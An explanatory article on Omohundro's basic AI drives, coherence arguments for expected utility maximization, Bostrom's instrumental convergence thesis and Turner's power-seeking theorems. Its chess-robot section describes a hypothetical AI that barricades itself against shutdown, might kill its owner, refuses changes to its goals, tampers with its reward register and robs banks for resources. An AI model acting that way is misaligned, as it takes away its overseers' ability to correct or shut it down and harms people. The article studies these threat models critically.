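# Agents as expected utility maximizers: Omohundro's AI drives and the decision-theoretic picture of advanced AI

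## What an expected utility maximizer and an optimization process are

Much early writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, pictured an advanced AI as an agent, a system that chooses actions based on their likely consequences. Such an agent ranks possible outcomes by how well they meet its goal and takes the action with the best prospects. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, calls it an expected utility maximizer. Writers used this picture to argue that capable AI systems of any design would come to behave this way, and that they would then tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from being changed, and gather resources, almost regardless of what those goals were.

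The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this case to an audience in San Francisco on 9 September 2007 (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007). That October he posted a paper with the mathematics, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). In March 2008 he gave a ten-minute version in Memphis, titled "The Basic AI Drives", and later published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Between June and October 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, supplied a second vocabulary in a series of blog posts about "optimization processes". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated Omohundro's drives as the instrumental convergence thesis.

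### Preferences, utilities and gambles

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best but doesn't measure how much an agent prefers one to another. A utility function does this by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In Omohundro's example, a chess program's utility for a possible future is the number of games it wins in that future. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each changes no choice. Only comparisons between differences in utility are meaningful, for example that the step from B to C is worth twice the step from A to B.

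Few actions lead to one certain outcome, so the agent also needs probabilities for what each action would bring about. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, each weighted by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An expected utility maximizer takes the action for which this sum is highest. The utilities represent what the agent wants and the probabilities represent what it believes, and Omohundro stresses that the theory keeps the two separate.

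Yudkowsky illustrates the sum with an agent that values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. Someone offers to take one apple from the agent, flip a coin, and give it an orange on heads or three plums on tails. The gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × (3 × 0.5) = 1.75, compared with 1 for keeping the apple, so the agent trades.

Both outcomes of that bet are better than an apple, so a ranking alone would have been enough to accept it. If the tails prize is only a single plum, a ranking is no longer enough, because heads is better than the apple and tails is worse. The agent can still decide by comparing utilities. The bet has an expected utility of 1.25 and the apple has a utility of 1, so the agent trades. An agent that values an orange at only 1.2 apples ranks the three fruits in the same order, but its expected utility for the bet is 0.85, so it keeps its apple.

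### Calculating, and acting as if

The definition used here concerns only what an agent chooses, so the agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities. A program that stores a table of utilities and computes the expected utility of each action before every move is an expected utility maximizer, and so is a program that has no such table but still always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

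Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator shows that someone can choose as if he had put a price on a life without having done so. The administrator wants to save as many lives as his budget allows, and would find it indecent to price a life. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option above $600,000, and no options fall in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well, though he has neither figure in mind.

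Omohundro relies on this looser sense. He says that he does not care whether a system consists of neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms: any agent must behave "as if" it maximizes expected utility, or else lose resources for no gain by its own lights. (That argument, with its axioms and money pumps, belongs to the next section.)

But without some limit on the utility functions allowed, everything qualifies in the looser sense. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, which an observer can credit with the goal of setting the room to 20°. The paper also recalls a classical result about inferring goals from behaviour, that a utility function assigning zero to every outcome is consistent with anything a system does, since no action is then better than any other.

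In the comments on Yudkowsky's *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), one reader described a program that alternates forever between outputting A and B. It cannot be maximizing a utility function that ranks one of the two states above the other, because it keeps leaving the better state. A second reader replied that the program is a perfect maximizer if the whole alternating history has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0. The first reader then granted that every agent is trivially a utility maximizer if utilities can be assigned to entire histories. The claim that an AI "acts as if it maximizes expected utility" is therefore informative only if it specifies what the utilities are assigned to, since a utility function fitted to behaviour afterwards predicts nothing new.

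### Optimization processes

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recounts how he developed his idea of an optimization process from three examples: human intelligence, natural selection, and a device in an unfinished science-fiction story that forced certain outcomes to occur by a purely physical effect. The three have little in common internally, but each restricts the future to a narrow range of possibilities. He uses the term for anything that steers the world into a small set of outcomes ranked high in some ordering.

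He chose the term "optimization process" because it doesn't imply a mind. "Goal" suggests a creature that wants something, and people who start from goals soon end up debating whether a machine would notice that its goals were foolish. Natural selection has no goals, but it has produced butterflies, which no engineer can yet build. He also preferred "process" to "optimizer" because often no single agent does all the optimizing. Building a nuclear power plant, for example, takes an economy and a history of science as well as a construction crew.

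Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to measure the power of such a process. Take the outcome it reached. Count all the possible outcomes that rank at least as high, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and convert the fraction to bits:

power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

If there are 4,096 possible outcomes and the process reaches the fourth best, four outcomes are at least as good. The fraction is 4/4,096, or 1/1,024, so the optimization power is 10 bits. Each additional bit halves the fraction, so 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million. If the outcomes form a continuum, a measure of volume replaces the count.

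Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange them would make a vehicle of any kind, so the car is highly optimized. It is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible.

In a follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he interprets the same figure as a degree of surprise, or how improbable a result this good would be without optimization. He concludes that highly optimized results are strong evidence that an optimization process produced them. One reader correctly objected that the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the result is both with and without an optimizer, and the measure includes only the second probability. If any optimizer at work would have exerted at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

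### The prediction test and some hard cases

Any outcome ranks first in some ordering of outcomes if the ordering can be invented afterwards. Yudkowsky therefore requires that calling something an optimizer improve prediction. In terms of message length, a description of what a system wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens next by more than its own length. A human playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict that Deep Blue will win far more easily than they can predict its moves. With a billiard shot, the individual steps are easier to predict than the result, because one has to follow each collision to know where the balls will stop.

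*Measuring Optimization Power* also requires that no simpler description that leaves out optimization does as well. A coin that always lands heads fails this condition, because saying that it "wants" to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does.

That condition is easily lost when the test is turned into a formula. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a system has a goal by how much assuming the goal helps to predict its behavior. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. The measure assumes that the mouse pursues the cheese with some degree of competence, fits that degree to its behavior, and compares the resulting predictions with random guessing. For a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the average log probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, which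 gives a score of 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the utility of cheese leaves the scores unchanged, as it should. But the always-heads coin also scores 0.69 if its landing is treated as a decision with a utility of 1 for heads, because the formula compares the goal hypothesis with chance and not with the plain statement that the coin always lands heads.

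In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan (2018) gives the example of a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. Far more water stays in the bottle than if the cap were missing or had a hole in it, so a definition based only on results would count the cap as an optimizer of water retention. Filan concedes that Yudkowsky's prediction test excludes it, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more simply.

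His second case, his own liver, is harder to dismiss. The liver is complicated and difficult to describe, and without it he would earn nothing, so his bank balance is much higher than it would otherwise be. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance. Filan concludes that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings. He wants this for a practical reason too. He would like to inspect a program and find out whether it optimizes before running it, but a definition based on useful prediction stops working once the inspector has the source code and can compute the behaviour directly.

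Others doubt that there is such a fact. Abel and colleagues argue that any verdict on agency depends on prior choices, such as where to draw the system's boundary and which goals to count as meaningful. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Yudkowsky calls his own criterion epistemic and allows that a powerful enough mind could treat a human being as a collection of moving parts. This dependence on the observer seems tolerable when forecasting what a system will do, but it is a defect for Filan's purpose. One comment on Filan's post suggests a partial solution by noting that a superintelligent bottle cap would stay on the bottle in a great many hostile circumstances, while an ordinary one would stay on in very few. An experimenter can test the range of circumstances in which a system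 still produces its result.

Natural selection, which helped to inspire the notion of an optimization process, does not always fit it either. Suppose that allele A (one variant of a gene) displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. A population can then pass from C to B to A and back to C, with a fitter variant taking over at each step. No ranking puts all three in order, so there is no set of "outcomes at least as good" to count, and Yudkowsky accepts that one cannot interpret the cycling as optimization. However, a cycle in behaviour need not mean a cycle in preferences. For example, a prisoner who is offered food, water or a good book every few hours will sensibly vary his choice.

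### Counting outcomes, and effort

The number of bits depends on how an observer groups the possible outcomes. In the 10-bit case, the result was among the best 4 of 4,096 outcomes. If an observer sorts the 4,092 inferior outcomes into just four kinds and keeps the top four distinct, the result is among the best 4 of 8, and the same process scores one bit instead of ten.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, the probabilities of outcomes if the agent does nothing. Optimization power is then −log₂ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. This measure sensibly implies that getting a taco takes more optimization in a desert than in Berkeley. But a commenter on the paper objected that finding the right default is nearly the whole problem, since one must already know what makes tacos hard to get in deserts.

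The measure also doesn't account for effort. If one button delivers a taco and another delivers the best possible world, pressing either is equally easy, but the original measure assigns vastly more bits to pressing the second. Readers of *Optimization* pointed out that if the measure ignores time and computation, the best optimizer is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky responds by distinguishing power from intelligence. Power is what a process achieves, and intelligence is power divided by the resources used, which is why he calls evolution stupid by human standards. This answers the objection about exhaustive search but doesn't solve the button problem, because there the environment produces the outcome.

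### What an ordering leaves out

Because the measure uses only ranks, it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes earns about 0.6 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include utilities by counting how much of the default expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Adding a catastrophe with zero probability then drives the score towards zero.

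A newer approach uses the sizes of the values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimizing power as a parameter of a "Boltzmann optimizer", which shifts probability towards outcomes of higher value. In a four-state example, power 0 leaves the initial distribution unchanged, power 1 makes the two better states more likely, and power 10 makes only the best state more likely. But in a rule of this type, doubling every value has the same effect as doubling the power, so the power figure means little without fixed units of value.

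Yudkowsky saw that a ranking of outcomes is enough only when the outcome has already been reached. Rating a *plan*, whose outcome is uncertain, requires a utility function and probabilities. One can then ask how few of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates why a ranking is not enough. Five states rank A < B < C < D < E, and an agent must choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected utility of 2.4. Without any change in the ranking, the second gamble is better if E is worth 5 (3.0 to 2.4), and the first is better if E is worth 3.5 (2.4 to 2.1).

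An expected utility maximizer has a settled answer to every choice of this kind. Natural selection makes no such choices. Mutations arise and some of their carriers die, but nothing weighs a likely D against a less likely E. A process can therefore exert many bits of optimization without being an expected utility maximizer, and it takes a further argument to show that a powerful system handles risk consistently.

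## The argument that capable systems will come to maximize expected utility

Omohundro argues that a system able to change itself will become an expected utility maximizer, at least in the long run. His argument depends on this ability because power alone does not make something an expected utility maximizer. Natural selection, for example, achieves a great deal without weighing risks.

### From self-improvement to rationality

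The argument starts with a system that has some goal and can rewrite its own software. A faster algorithm or a better way of learning would improve its results from then on, so it has a strong reason to make such changes. But a change that subtly altered the goal would do lasting damage by the system's present standards. Its later versions will modify themselves too, and they can serve the present goal only if they can tell what it is. In his Memphis talk, Omohundro concludes that a system whose goal is only implicit in an algorithm will work out what the goal is and state it explicitly. If it has several goals, it must also decide how much of one to give up for another, and a utility function records these tradeoffs.

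The system then looks for vulnerabilities in itself, which Omohundro defines as anything that uses up resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. Earlier theories of rational choice began with axioms that a rational agent was supposed to accept. Omohundro thought it hard to argue that an AI that had evolved in some complicated way would obey anyone's axioms, and more convincing to show that disobeying them wastes resources.

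Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a simple example. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. He then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. He now has the slice he began with and one penny less, and the trades can start again. A money pump is a series of trades like this, in which the agent accepts every trade but ends up worse off by its own preferences. The buyer has followed a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect he cares about and better in none. He would avoid the pump if he ranked the toppings in any consistent order.

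Writers on AI call this a coherence argument: a capable agent will act as an expected utility maximizer because otherwise it would give up things it values and get nothing in return. Omohundro sees markets and evolution as pushing agents in the same direction, but they remove only weaknesses that rivals now exploit or that arise in practice. He once watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper for hours, and it came back every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among such bumpers, selection would have favored birds that ignored them. He argues that a self-improving system would instead consider every situation in which it could lose resources for nothing and fix the fault in advance, unless the fix took too many resources. As it removed these faults, it would approach an expected utility maximizer.

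Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, considers a system with *N* steps ahead of it and, at each step, *S* possible sensory inputs and *A* possible actions. Finding the best action by direct computation takes on the order of *N* × *S*^*N* × *A*^*N* operations, which is 10²¹ for ten steps, ten inputs and ten actions. Real systems can therefore only approximate expected utility maximization, but he expects them to come closer to it as they gain resources.

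He also gives a reason that does not depend on self-improvement. The designers of Israel's Iron Dome missile defense must weigh the harm an incoming rocket might do against the price of two $50,000 interceptors. Inconsistent trade-offs could lead to deaths, so the designers have a strong motive to make the system's trade-offs consistent from the start.

### The theorem and its axioms

The mathematics comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. An agent's preferences fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

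- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. The pizza buyer violates this.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z, whatever Z is. The same holds for any other odds that leave some chance of each.
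- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to a certain Y when the risk of Z is small enough, and prefers Y when the risk of Z is large enough.

Omohundro credits the theorem with showing that an agent is open to pointless losses unless it maximizes expected utility. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who are critics of his argument, interpret the theorem the same way in *AI prediction case study 5*. But the theorem only connects the axioms to a utility function, and none of the axioms refers to losses. Showing that violating an axiom exposes an agent to losses takes a further argument for each axiom.

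The case for modeling advanced AI as an expected utility maximizer therefore needs three premises. The first, exploitability, is that an agent that violates any of the axioms can be led through a series of trades to a sure loss. The second, avoidance, is that advanced AI will not be open to such losses. The third, informativeness, is that knowing a system maximizes expected utility helps predict what it will do.

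### Exploitability

The pizza trades are the argument for transitivity. For independence, Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment on gambling. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, although the second pair is just the first with every chance of winning halved. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

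U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million)

and the second requires 0.5 × U($1 million) < 0.45 × U($5 million), which is the same inequality reversed. No utility function fits both.

To turn this into a money pump, imagine a switch set to a certain $1 million. Someone is about to flip a coin, and the player gets whatever the switch selects if it lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. Before the flip, he has a 50% chance of $1 million. He pays a penny to move the switch to a 90% chance of $5 million, which gives him a 45% chance of $5 million overall. If the coin lands tails, he prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving it alone would have saved him both pennies. This works only on a player who doesn't think ahead. A player who knows he will switch back after tails can see that the first penny would buy him nothing, so he keeps it.

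The theorem takes the probabilities as given, and a related argument gives a reason for an agent's beliefs to obey the laws of probability. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Someone offers it 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails in return for one apple. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple. A set of bets that loses whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The argument restricts an agent's beliefs but not its preferences.

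The argument looks weakest on the completeness axiom. For example, an agent choosing between a job in Lisbon (A), the same job with slightly lower pay (A-minus), and a very different job in Nairobi (B) might prefer A to A-minus but be unable to rank either against B. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A-minus.

Suppose the agent holds A and gets a chance to swap it for B, and later to swap B for A-minus. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but if it makes both, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A. It can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it then refuses A-minus and keeps B. Since it never preferred A-minus to B, this doesn't go against its preferences. An agent with transitive strict preferences that knows which trades are coming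 can escape every money pump of this kind by following the rule, without ever having to rank A against B.

The lack of support for completeness is a serious gap, because an agent with incomplete preferences has no single utility function to maximize, and the usual money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. Omohundro's list of vulnerabilities includes circular preferences and losing bets, but not an inability to rank some options. Yudkowsky describes his own demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the actual theorem. But Wald's theorem also assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't be used to establish them.

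The best reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences does better by filling them. Suppose the agent consists of two evaluators, each with a veto, and will face one of two trades with equal probability. One trade is worth +3 to the first evaluator and −1 to the second, and the other is the reverse. Whichever trade comes, one evaluator will veto it, so the agent gains nothing. If the agent commits beforehand to accept either trade, each evaluator expects ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1, so refusing both is worse for both evaluators. An agent that plans to capture every gain of this kind will act as if it were maximizing a fixed weighted sum of the two evaluators' utilities, which amounts to having one utility function.

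The reply works only if the agent can foresee its choices and commit to a plan. An agent that faces its choices one at a time has no such reason to accept a trade that one of its evaluators opposes, and by refusing it misses an opportunity but loses nothing it already had. Still, a system that can rewrite itself is well placed to make commitments, so the reply applies better to Omohundro's self-improving system than to most agents.

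Nobody seems to have a sure-loss argument for continuity. The closest thing concerns an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would take a certain B over any gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. If A minus a penny is still better than B, then it is also better than every such gamble. So the agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to remove a risk of one in a billion. The agent gets something for its money each time, though paying the penny may look foolish. An agent that regards some disaster as infinitely bad would behave this way, and it is not obvious that a capable system couldn't. Giving up continuity also does less damage than giving up completeness, since the agent can still act on a ranked list of utility functions, with the second breaking ties in the first.

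### Avoidance

Even if every violation exposed a capable system to some loss, the system might leave some violations in place. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an agent can be exploitable in theory without being exploited much in practice. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they don't generally lose money over and over to the same blatant trick. An AI that was equally good at limiting its losses would have little reason to remove its remaining violations. An expected utility maximizer would not accept even small avoidable losses, but this system is not yet an expected utility maximizer.

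To exploit a circular preference, someone has to know about it and control the goods involved. A swindler usually has easier methods, such as lying, which also works on victims with consistent preferences. There is some evidence from companies that agents can survive with inconsistent preferences. If three directors rank three plans as X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, a majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. Yet companies in very competitive markets still let their boards vote by majority. Bostrom, who adopted much of Omohundro's argument, remarked that Dutch books give no strong general reason to remove all incoherence.

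Omohundro would answer that a self-improving system, unlike markets and evolution, looks ahead. It can anticipate situations it has never met, so it will fix more faults than evolution would. But he also lets it weigh the resources each repair would take. Such a system will fix only the faults it expects to matter, so it won't remove every irrationality.

Repairing preferences can also conflict with the first step of his argument, that the system wants its successors to serve its present goals. To break the pizza cycle, the buyer must reverse one of his three preferences, say the one for mushrooms over onions. His later self will then pay to exchange mushrooms for onions, which he presently considers worse. Armstrong and colleagues raise a related worry about values that the system fails to include in its utility function. An expected utility maximizer sacrifices anything outside that function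 for the smallest gain in utility, so a system with a limited understanding of itself might judge it too dangerous to become one.

They also use people as a test case. Many people don't try to become more rational, and some actively avoid it, like the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to serve Satan. Another of their examples is people who sacrifice some of their mental ability for other pleasures. One reader fairly objected that rationality is supposed to be useful as a means, so giving some of it up for something wanted for its own sake is no evidence against the thesis. The authors accept as nearly certain that AI systems *could* develop in the way Omohundro describes. They think the claim that AI systems very likely *would* depends on whether the benefits of being less exploitable outweigh the risks of conversion, which is most plausible where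 competition is fierce.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes a weaker claim. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that if a powerful machine's remaining mistakes are too subtle for humans to see, it will look coherent to them, and they may as well model it as an expected utility maximizer. This seems right for mistakes that persist because they are hard to find. It is less convincing for faults that are easy to find but not worth repairing, like the directors' voting cycle.

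### Informativeness

The program that alternates between A and B, described earlier, was a maximizer only if utilities could attach to entire histories. Rohin Shah argued that any behavior can be described as maximizing utility in this way, and Grace (2021) sets out his argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* before replying to it. Even a creature that twitches on the ground is a perfect maximizer if it wants to make those twitches, given the whole history of the world. Grace compares it to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home because they wanted a short visit, not because they fell for a money pump. The pizza buyer may likewise have wanted to pass through all three toppings and thought a penny a fair price.

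The claim is no longer empty if utilities attach to states of the world, meaning how things stand at a particular time. The buyer, who ends up with the same slice and less money, is then worse off. Yudkowsky's examples depend on some such restriction. But the theorem applies to whatever we count as an outcome, and a state described in enough detail to include records of the past is hardly different from a history.

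The restriction has to come from facts about how people build AI. Developers mostly want results, such as a program that passes its tests, and training that scores results will tend to weed out systems that waste effort going in circles. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes, but it is an empirical reason and doesn't depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Grace answers Shah differently. If every behavior fits some utility function, coherence rules out no behavior, but it could still make some behaviors much more likely than others. She also argues that coherence depends on the preferences that actually produce the behavior, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function to fit it. Her example is an assistant program that offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then accepts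 a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6, a dollar more than at the start, and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it really wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it is failing by its own standards, and both the program and its makers have a reason to correct this.

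Grace expects such corrections to be modest. A system that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on twelve than come to want one exact sequence of trades. It will then pursue roughly the same goals as before, with less waste. This is a plausible guess about most systems that have something like preferences, though Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. That pressure has not yet made humans consistent about the Allais gambles. If a system has nothing like preferences, the argument may not apply to it directly, although its makers' preferences and competition with other systems could have a similar effect.

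Armstrong and colleagues observe that general statements about utility maximizers tend to hold only for those with relatively simple goals. They consider it reasonable to assume that an AI's goals would be relatively simple, because most of the goals people have proposed for AI are far simpler than human morality.

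## The drives said to follow from having a goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a basic AI drive as a tendency that an advanced AI will show unless something explicitly counteracts it. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot with a very simple goal, in which utility is the number of chess games it wins against good players, and argues that it would turn out to be dangerous. He had used the same example in his Memphis talk, which was based on the 2007 paper. The derivations below assume that the robot maximizes expected utility.

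### What the chess robot would do

Suppose the robot is about to win ten games, after which its owner will unplug it. It could instead abandon those games and barricade the door, with a 90% chance of keeping its power on and winning another 1,000. Resisting gives it an expected 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 wins, compared with 10 if it finishes its games and lets the owner in. The robot would resist even if the barricade had only a 2% chance of holding, because that would still give it 20 expected wins. It resists because it needs power to win games, not because it fears death or values its survival for its own sake.

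If only today's wins count and there is time for five more, resisting scores 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −5.5, so the robot lets its owner pull the plug. Self-protection therefore depends on how far into the future the goal extends. It also depends on what else the utility function contains. If the function subtracted 1,000 wins for obstructing the owner, resisting would score −110 even with the long horizon. The original function has no penalty for obstruction or murder, so Omohundro expects the robot to kill its owner if it thinks he will keep trying to unplug it.

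For the same reason, the robot would guard against lesser damage. It would harden its body, store its data in several places and perhaps make copies of itself. Even with copies, it would still protect itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to chess than of anyone else's.

The robot would also resist changes to its utility function. Suppose a programmer wants to make it value checkers as well, after which it would win 600 games of each instead of 1,000 games of chess. The new function would score this future at 1,200, but the robot decides with its present function, which gives checkers no value, so it compares 600 with 1,000 and refuses. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires this, because an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. That may be right about what is irrational, but an expected utility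 maximizer that compares the two futures beforehand will still choose the one with more chess.

Omohundro gave three exceptions in Memphis, all of which arise because a utility function has to exist somewhere in the physical world:

- The function might refer to itself. If a system's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, it does best by rewriting that function.
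- Storing the function might be expensive, so the system deletes parts that it never expects to use.
- In a conflict, the system might add a desire for revenge, even costly revenge, and reveal it to an opponent as a deterrent.

The revenge case seems most likely to matter, since it could arise wherever powerful systems deal with one another. Omohundro later added that, to avoid destruction, a defeated military system might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones.

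The robot also needs a record of its success, such as a register that counts its wins. If its utility is the number in the register, it can give up chess and just increase the number. Omohundro compares this to rats that refused food and kept pressing a lever wired to their pleasure centers. If its utility is the number of games it actually wins, a false count gains it nothing and could mislead it about which strategies work, so it has a reason to protect the register from tampering, including its own. The drive to protect the register therefore follows only if the builders define the goal in terms of the world rather than the measurement.

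More resources would help the robot too. It could use computing power to search for better moves, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Omohundro concludes that it would be motivated to break into computers and rob banks. But the drives can conflict, and he doesn't work out how they balance. For example, a failed robbery might get the robot unplugged, which would lose it 1,000 future wins. If the robbery had a one in ten chance of success, the money would have to bring more than 9,000 extra wins to be worth the risk.

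Efficiency and self-improvement follow more easily, since a better search algorithm would help the chess robot in every later game. The robot would also shift computing time between tasks until an extra hour on openings added as many wins as an extra hour on endgames. Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement by making a system averse to changing its own code, since the system could build another program to do the forbidden computation.

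### From one goal to almost any goal

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalizes the argument with two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, so a highly intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for some exceptions, such as an agent that strongly wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, so it does not imply that developers are likely to build such an agent, or that they could easily give an AI whatever goal they liked.

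The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because those goals would help across a wide range of final goals and situations. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares these goals to refuelling, which almost all drivers sometimes need to do, wherever they are going.

Bostrom proposes five such goals: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He considers goal-content integrity more fundamental than survival, because a software agent that can copy itself or switch bodies has little reason to preserve any one body.

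He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one. The chess robot likewise resists because it compares 890 with 0, and it would stop resisting if the numbers changed.

An agent whose goal looks limited may still have these drives. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Another inspection would make it slightly more certain, and more resources would allow more inspections. If nothing else it could do has a higher expected utility, it will go on checking and acquiring resources forever. But it would stop if it counted the effort as even a small loss. For example, if another inspection raises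 the probability of success by one in a million, and the agent counts the effort as a loss of two millionths of the value of success, it is better off stopping.

Most of Bostrom's own qualifications concern tradeoffs like this. An agent without the technology to acquire resources easily may find that getting more isn't worth the effort, and one with access to reliable experts may have little need for more intelligence of its own. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Rivals may claim the available resources first, or make it useful for an agent to adopt a new goal that others can verify, such as keeping promises. An agent might also have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate. Bostrom says that strategic considerations among several superintelligent agents complicate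 the thesis in ways nobody fully understands.

### Counting goals

To say how wide a "wide range" of goals is, one needs some way of counting them. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others:

- Off → D
- On → A, B or C

If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, three quarters of its possible goals give it a reason to stay on. None of these goals includes survival, but staying on gives the agent access to more of the outcomes it might want.

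Turner, Smith and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They use Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which an agent moves through a finite set of states and receives a reward in each. For any assignment of rewards to states, they consider every way of rearranging the same rewards. With rewards of 5, 2, 1 and 0 for the four outcomes above, there are 24 arrangements. The 5 falls on A, B or C in 18 of them and on D in 6, so staying on is optimal three times as often.

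In the general case, suppose one action keeps a broad set of options open and another a narrow set, and the broad set contains a copy of the narrow one once the states are relabelled. Under some further conditions, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to the states make the broad action optimal as make the narrow action optimal. For agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, Turner and colleagues show that most assignments favour avoiding shutdown if there are several other states where the agent could settle. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying at once leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's actual score. An agent that cares only about the next state need not have this tendency, which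 is consistent with the example of the chess robot that counts only today's wins.

The theorem gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements are more likely in practice, because designers try to specify good rewards. If designers made D the favourite 70% of the time, only 30% of agents would prefer to stay on. The theorem also assumes that agents act optimally and can observe their whole environment. The further claim that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

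Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the approach to agents that learn or choose imperfectly. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the original result. He wrote that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its behaviour.

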